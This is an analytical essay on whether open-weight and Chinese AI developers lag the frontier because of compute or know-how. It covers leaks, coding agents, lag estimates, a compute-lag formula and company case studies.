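The management scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal described this problem in 1990, using the term absorptive capacity for a company's ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends mainly on what the company already knows, and that much of the ability develops as a by-product of the company's own research. A company that gave up research because it could copy would therefore gradually become worse at copying.

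The way two followers use compute fits this account. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Z.ai use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, and concluded that knowledge leaking from the leaders does not let them skip the experiments. The two companies may also need some of those experiments to use the leaders' ideas at all. The compute figures can't confirm this, because both companies also do original research.

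Absorptive capacity also affects how much a team gains from a leak. In the running example, the leader spent 100 units, while follower A spends 52 with a skilled team or 67 with an inexperienced one. Suppose leaked code and logs could save the skilled team 20 units but the inexperienced team only 5.

| Follower A's team | Cost before the leak | Cost after the leak | Discount after the leak |
|---|---|---|---|
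| Experienced | 52 | 32 | 68% |
| Inexperienced | 67 | 62 | 38% |

The gap between the two teams doubles from 15 units to 30. If real leaks work like this, they give the most help to the followers closest to the frontier, who are also the ones the leader has most reason to worry about.

### Can coding agents stand in for practitioners?

Followers can get engineering skill from AI coding agents as well as from hiring people and learning from practice. They already use these agents widely to write software, and DeepSeek also uses them to build training tasks. These examples mostly involve ordinary programming and tasks that a program can check, so they are weaker evidence that an agent could find out why a run on 100,000 chips had stalled.

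Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *PRAXIS* that agents have trouble with unwritten conventions. A coding agent based on DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 19.1% of tasks from specialised software projects when it had access to all the files. The rate rose to about 23% when they also gave it the exact pieces of existing code that each solution depended on. Adding summaries of what that code did raised the rate by only about one more percentage point.

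In one failed task, the agent had to write a function that sets up a search system. Its code ran without an error but failed every test.

- The project puts every search query into a fixed template before converting it to numbers. Stored text has to go through the same template or the two won't match, but nothing in the project states this rule. The agent left the template out.
- Other parts of the program look up the language model in a shared register. The agent didn't add its model to the register, so those parts would silently use a default model.

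The agent never looked for either rule or showed any sign that it suspected something was missing. An engineer new to the project would probably make the same mistakes, but could ask a colleague.

Jiang and colleagues then had the agent practise inside the project.

1. They removed the body of an existing function and left its name and description.
2. The agent wrote its own version.
3. A program ran both versions on the same inputs and reported every difference.
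4. The agent revised its version until the differences disappeared or it ran out of attempts.
5. It wrote down what it had learned and linked each note to the relevant code, so that the note would appear whenever an agent worked on that code again.

This raised the pass rate by 16.7%, in relative terms, over the best competing method. Some of what the researchers call tacit knowledge had simply not been written down, since the agent could state it in a note after making the mistake.

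The practice method needs a working copy of the original code to supply the correct answers, so it could make a leak of training code much more useful. A follower that obtained the leader's code could have agents rebuild it function by function and record the unwritten rules, which would otherwise take engineers months. The method would help less with know-how about hardware. An agent can compare two versions of a short function with little compute, but it would need the cluster itself to discover something like Meta's 45-second power-control delay.

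The low pass rates in the study are also weak evidence about the best agents now available, because DeepSeek-V3.2 dates from 2025 and followers can rent much stronger models. The leaders have even stronger ones, since they keep their most capable models for internal use. Epoch AI warns that leaders can also run more copies of the best models on their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed the same. In April 2026 it considered the gains from this "maybe noticeable but not game-changing" and expected that to change within a few years. The much faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss since February could be an early sign, although it has other possible explanations.

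How agents affect the lag depends on how the follower's agents compare with the leader's. Suppose the follower is six months of unaided research behind, and public agents double its speed. It now needs only three months to reach the leader's present level. But if the leader's internal agents triple its own speed, the gap grows by a month of unaided research every month. After six months the lag is back to six months, and after a year it is nine. If the leader's agents also double its speed, the lag stays at three months.

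## Telling a know-how gap from a compute gap

If a shortage of chips explained the whole lag between followers and leaders, the difference in compute should predict its length, and any lag beyond that would point to missing know-how. That test needs a reliable measure of the lag, but published estimates range from about three to 18 months.

### The current estimates

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) took the best open-weight model on 3 December and looked up when a public closed model first reached its score on the Progress Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. Epoch AI made a similar comparison on its own Capabilities Index for every day from January to late May 2026 and averaged the results. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports a cybersecurity version of that index. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran its own hacking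 tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, evaluated DeepSeek's V4-Pro on nine benchmarks. DeepSeek's own estimate comes from the investor minutes that Zhang summarised.

| Source | Follower | Field | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |
| Epoch AI, January–May 2026 | Best open-weight model each day | General | 4 months on average |
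| AISI, mid-2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | General | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek, May 2026 | DeepSeek as a company | General | 12–18 months |

### Why the estimates differ

The choice of benchmark matters most. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, and within weeks people could cite a lag of anything from zero to more than seven months for the same model. The figures below come from Raschka, from Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) and from scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

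| Yardstick | Kimi K3's lag |
|---|---|
| Front-end coding, judged by users of the Arena site | None; ahead of Claude Fable 5 |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis Progress Index | 95 days |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, preliminary score | 4.4–5.3 months |
| FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | More than 7 months |

Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index, according to scaling01, and Moonshot's models are strong at both. Epoch AI's index estimates how much ability a model needs to score 50% on each benchmark and how sharply scores rise with ability. It then finds the single ability level that best predicts all of a model's results, instead of using hand-picked weights. A model that does well only on easy or popular tests therefore gains less on this index.

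Public tests also make followers look closer to the frontier than they are, because developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open models 4–6 months behind on public tests and 8–10 months behind on tests with secret questions. The gap also grows somewhat on AISI's longer hacking exercises, according to the newsletter Import AI (2026). Some estimates rest on very little data. For example, CAISI based its preliminary cyber score for Kimi K3 on one benchmark with 41 tasks.

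The measured lag also depends on the rule for deciding when a follower has caught up. Epoch AI recalculates its index many times with resampled benchmark results, and treats an open model as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If Epoch AI instead required the open model's main score to be higher, the average lag would rise from four months to six.

All these comparisons date the leader's ability from a public release. According to scaling01, Anthropic's staff could use a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026. Selected customers got the model on 7 April, and everyone else could buy Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 rates as about equally capable, from early June. Dating this level of ability from Fable 5 therefore puts it about three and a half months late. Followers also test their models before release, so the lag is understated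 by less than that, but scaling01 thinks American companies spend longer on safety testing.

Most estimates also look backwards, measuring how long ago the leader had the capabilities the follower has now. A forward-looking estimate predicts how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current capabilities. The two are equal if both sides improve at the same steady rate, but not after the leader makes a sudden jump. In July, scaling01 put Kimi K3 about five months behind on Epoch AI's index. It also projected that Moonshot and Z.ai would need between 6.6 and 12.5 months from April to match Mythos Preview, with central estimates of just under nine months.

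Events since then suggest the wait was at the short end of that range. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was level with Claude Fable 5.1, a newer model than Fable 5, on Artificial Analysis's Progress Index. The release came seven months after Mythos Preview, though this index is more favourable than the one scaling01 used. In hacking, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, puts the wait at five months. On Epoch AI's cyber index, however, GLM-5.3 scores 160 against 165 for Mythos Preview, so it had not quite caught up by that measure.

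Forecasts that extend a trend in the gap have done worse. Dborin's *Prediction* used the closing gap to forecast that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but on that day Raschka found the best open model 93 days behind.

DeepSeek's estimate is the longest partly because it covers only one company, and in November Moonshot was ahead of DeepSeek's published models on most general measures. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) gives a range of six to 18 months for China's whole industry. Liang may also be comparing DeepSeek with what he believes the leaders have in-house, but neither account explains what he is comparing it with.

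### The lag that compute alone predicts

Suppose a follower knows everything the leader knows and differs only in having fewer chips. What counts for both is effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If the leader has R times the follower's compute, and effective compute grows g-fold a year on both sides, then the follower has today what the leader had L years ago, where g multiplied by itself L times equals R. Taking logarithms,

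L = ln(R) ÷ ln(g)

The growth factor g is the product of growth in computing capacity and improvement in methods. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Better methods had been halving the compute needed about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain each year. Together these give a g of about 7. But methods may now be improving faster, as the steep fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss suggests. If the compute needed now halves every four months, methods improve eightfold a year and g is about 20.

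| Leader's compute ÷ follower's | Predicted lag if g is 7 | Predicted lag if g is 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 months | 6 months |
| 7 | 12 months | 8 months |
| 10 | 14 months | 9 months |
| 20 | 18 months | 12 months |

The row for a sevenfold compute gap roughly matches the United States and China, which have received about 72% and 10% of the world's AI computing power since 2022, according to Bogaart and colleagues. The row for a twentyfold gap fits DeepSeek, which told investors that it had about a twentieth of the leaders' compute. DeepSeek's estimate that it lags by 12 to 18 months is exactly the range in the table, so the compute gap alone can explain the lag it reports.

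Most other observed lags are shorter than the table predicts for a tenfold gap. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, an eleventh of its guess for GPT-5. The formula gives a lag of 10 to 15 months for that gap, but Moonshot released the model less than six months after GPT-5, and it scored 148.2 on the Capabilities Index against GPT-5's 150.0.

A follower that lags less than predicted must be getting more out of each chip. With a tenfold shortage and a lag of four months, it would need methods about five times as efficient as the leader's if g is 7, and nearly four times if g is 20. Distillation could provide much of that gain, since Epoch AI guesses that it cuts the compute a follower needs several-fold. If so, copying works well and hidden know-how protects the leader very little.

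This interpretation depends on the four-month lag being correct. On secret benchmarks the lag is 8 to 10 months, which compute alone can explain, as the last column of the table shows. The lag would also be longer if it were measured from the leader's internal models instead of its public ones. The compute ratio is uncertain too. A leader uses much of its compute to serve customers and develop several models at once, while a small follower can use most of its chips for one model, so a tenfold gap in total compute may be a much smaller gap in compute for research and training.

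A lag longer than predicted would be just as hard to interpret. It could mean that the follower's methods are out of date, that its cluster wastes time, that it has fewer chips than outsiders believe or that it uses them for something else. The formula can include old methods. If a follower's methods are m years behind the leader's, and methods improve a-fold each year,

L = (ln(R) + m × ln(a)) ÷ ln(g)

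With a tenfold compute gap, a = 2.8 and g = 7, using methods six months out of date lengthens the follower's lag from 14 months to 17. If the follower then got as many chips as the leader, its old methods alone would leave it about three months behind. Using a cluster poorly has a similar effect. On Meta's figures for 100,000 chips, a follower without the company's new recovery method would be about four months behind an otherwise identical one that had it.

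These effects are large enough to matter commercially, but they are smaller than the differences between published estimates for Kimi K3 alone, so nobody can currently detect a three- or four-month know-how gap by subtracting a predicted lag from an observed one.

### The argument that compute explains the gap

Liang stated this position most strongly when he told investors that computing power explains every difference from American companies. He said that DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of NVIDIA's H-series chips. By his account, the largest American models use roughly 800 billion weights for each token, while the best Chinese ones use tens of billions. DeepSeek could not afford to train a model as large as the American ones even if it spent all the money it had just raised on compute.

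The record of the meeting is more credible than when it first circulated, because an institution that invested in DeepSeek told two reporters that its contents were genuine, according to *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. The wording remains uncertain because the transcript was made with speech recognition and tidied with AI. Liang was also speaking to investors, who would rather hear about a problem that money can solve, and his remarks about annotation point the other way.

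Other Chinese laboratory heads have been pessimistic about the gap, but they have not always said what causes it. Tang Jie of Z.ai said that it might be widening. Epoch AI quotes him in its argument that compute explains the gap. That argument starts from Anthropic's spending on compute in 2025, which was over ten times that of Z.ai and MiniMax combined.

Epoch AI doubts that copying can offset a tenfold compute shortage, partly because the leaders copy too. Leaders can also run more experiments, and some methods, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, bring larger gains at larger scale. Companies with a lot of compute also produced most of the major advances, including scaling laws and reasoning models, though this is little evidence of how easily others can copy those advances.

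A stable capability gap is weak evidence that compute explains the gap, because a constant shortage of know-how would also produce one. Epoch AI suspects that the capability gap has held roughly steady because the overall compute gap has too. But its estimates show the gap in training compute growing somewhat, while its estimate of the average lag rose only from three months, for 2023 to October 2025, to four. In Interconnects' *What comes next with open models*, Lambert calls it remarkable that open developers have stayed 6 to 18 months behind on far smaller budgets. He has since written, in a passage quoted on the site 4o4-ai, that he was surprised the closed companies' lead had not grown with their advantage in compute. If compute decided everything, that lead should have grown. He also thinks that closed models are more robust than open ones with similar benchmark scores, so the scores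 may understate the lead.

### Companies with plenty of chips that fell behind

A better test is to look for companies that have the chips and lag anyway. The best-known example is Meta, one of the world's largest buyers of AI chips. In July 2024 its Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind the closed frontier by Raschka's measure. Llama 4, released in April 2025, was widely considered a disappointment. That summer Meta hired senior researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals on exceptionally high pay and reorganised its AI work around them.

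Meta's next major model, Muse Spark, came out on 8 April 2026. It scored 155.1 on Epoch AI's index, above OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro from December (154.2) and just below Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February (155.3). That put Meta two to four months behind, about nine months after the hiring began. This fits the know-how explanation, since chips had not been enough and experienced people seem to have helped. But it also suggests that a company with money can buy most of the know-how it lacks within a year.

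Meta's case doesn't cleanly separate know-how from compute, because the company kept adding chips while it was hiring and Epoch AI has no estimate of the compute behind Muse Spark. Even after its recovery, Meta trailed Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Those three companies had all of the highest scores that Mantell and Stewart listed in October, which were between 166 and 169.

xAI provides a sharper comparison, because Epoch AI has estimated the compute for its Grok 4 model.

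| Model | Released | Estimated training compute | Capabilities Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 146.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 148.2 |

By these estimates, xAI used nearly eight times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. With a g of 7, that advantage should give a lead of about a year. But Grok 4 roughly matched o3, which OpenAI had released three months earlier. Within seven months, Moonshot had passed Grok 4's score using about 1/86 as much compute. Epoch AI concludes that Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size.

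If the estimates are right, this is the strongest evidence here that companies differ greatly in their skill at using compute. However, Epoch AI labels the figures for both Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative, and the uncertainty ranges of the two scores overlap. OpenAI may also have kept GPT-5 small to serve it cheaply to hundreds of millions of users. xAI has responded by building larger models. According to scaling01, the company, now part of SpaceX, was working on a model of about 10 trillion weights in July 2026.

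A company can lag without being short of chips or know-how, as Google did in 2026. Google designs its own chips and invented the transformer, and in February 2026 its Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 156.6, ahead of the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic at the time. By July, according to scaling01, Google's trend on the Artificial Analysis index had fallen behind those of the Chinese companies, and in early September its Gemini 3.8 Flash scored only 157. Gemini 4 Argon then scored 166 in October, three points behind the leaders. Google had evidently kept its know-how and had released smaller models while it worked on a large one, so an outsider who measured the gap in September would have wrongly taken it as a sign of weakness.

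The most recent case is Amazon, which runs the largest cloud-computing business and makes its own AI chips. Its open-weight Ergo model was 175 days behind the best closed models when it came out on 1 December. Moonshot has far fewer chips, but its Kimi K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days behind at its release. Microsoft is in a similar position to Amazon, and its MAI-Thinking-1 also trailed the best closed models. Both companies rent out much of their capacity and have close ties to a leading developer, so they may not have tried as hard as Moonshot.

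These companies trailed the frontier by about two to six months when their models came out, roughly the same lag as the best Chinese developers. Chips alone are clearly not enough to catch up, and among the followers, having more of them doesn't even predict who comes first.

### How experiments turn compute into know-how

A know-how gap is hard to separate from a compute gap because a developer gets much of its know-how by running experiments that use compute. At MiniMax and Z.ai, for example, experiments take up most of the research compute. A follower with fewer chips can run fewer of them.

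Liang likewise said the talent gap with America is essentially a shortage of chances to run experiments, according to the summary in 虎嗅网's *梁文锋投资者交流会* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu. On this view, DeepSeek's researchers are less experienced than American ones because they have had fewer chips to practise on. The gap in skill would be real, but a shortage of compute would have caused it.

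An invented example shows why such a gap would outlast the shortage.

1. The leader can afford 100 serious experiments a year, and one in ten yields a useful improvement. It therefore finds ten improvements a year, and half of them become public.
2. The follower has a tenth of the compute and can afford ten experiments. It uses five to make the public improvements work on its own machines. The other five yield half an improvement on average.
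3. The follower thus gains 5.5 improvements a year against the leader's ten. After two years it is nine behind.
4. It then gets as many chips as the leader. It uses five experiments on the public improvements, and the other 95 yield 9.5 more, so it gains 14.5 a year.
5. It closes the gap at 4.5 improvements a year and needs another two years to catch up.

In this example, the chip shortage causes the gap between the two companies' models during the last two years, even though their chips are equal by then. An observer who saw only those years would reasonably attribute the gap to know-how. An export control that caused a two-year chip shortage would have held the follower back for four years, and a test that compared the companies' current chips would miss this effect.

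Know-how also saves compute. A team that keeps its cluster busy, or spots a failing experiment early, gets more out of the same chips. DeepSeek's 8-bit training method had an effect similar to buying more hardware. The benefit compounds because a team can use the saved compute for more experiments. So neither a company's number of chips nor its number of skilled engineers measures compute or know-how alone.

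A sudden change in one company's chip supply would come closest to separating a know-how gap from a compute gap, and DeepSeek may have had such a change. Most of its 20,000 chips arrived in the two months before the investor meeting in May 2026, and it has since closed a funding round of more than 50 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). According to Zhang, the company wants to cut its lag to three to six months. If compute was the obstacle, its next large model should be much closer to the frontier than V4-Pro, which Digital Today reports was level with GPT-5, then eight months old. If DeepSeek first has to learn to use a larger cluster, or catch up on years of missed experiments, the improvement should come more slowly. The test is imperfect because the new money can also pay for annotation and staff.
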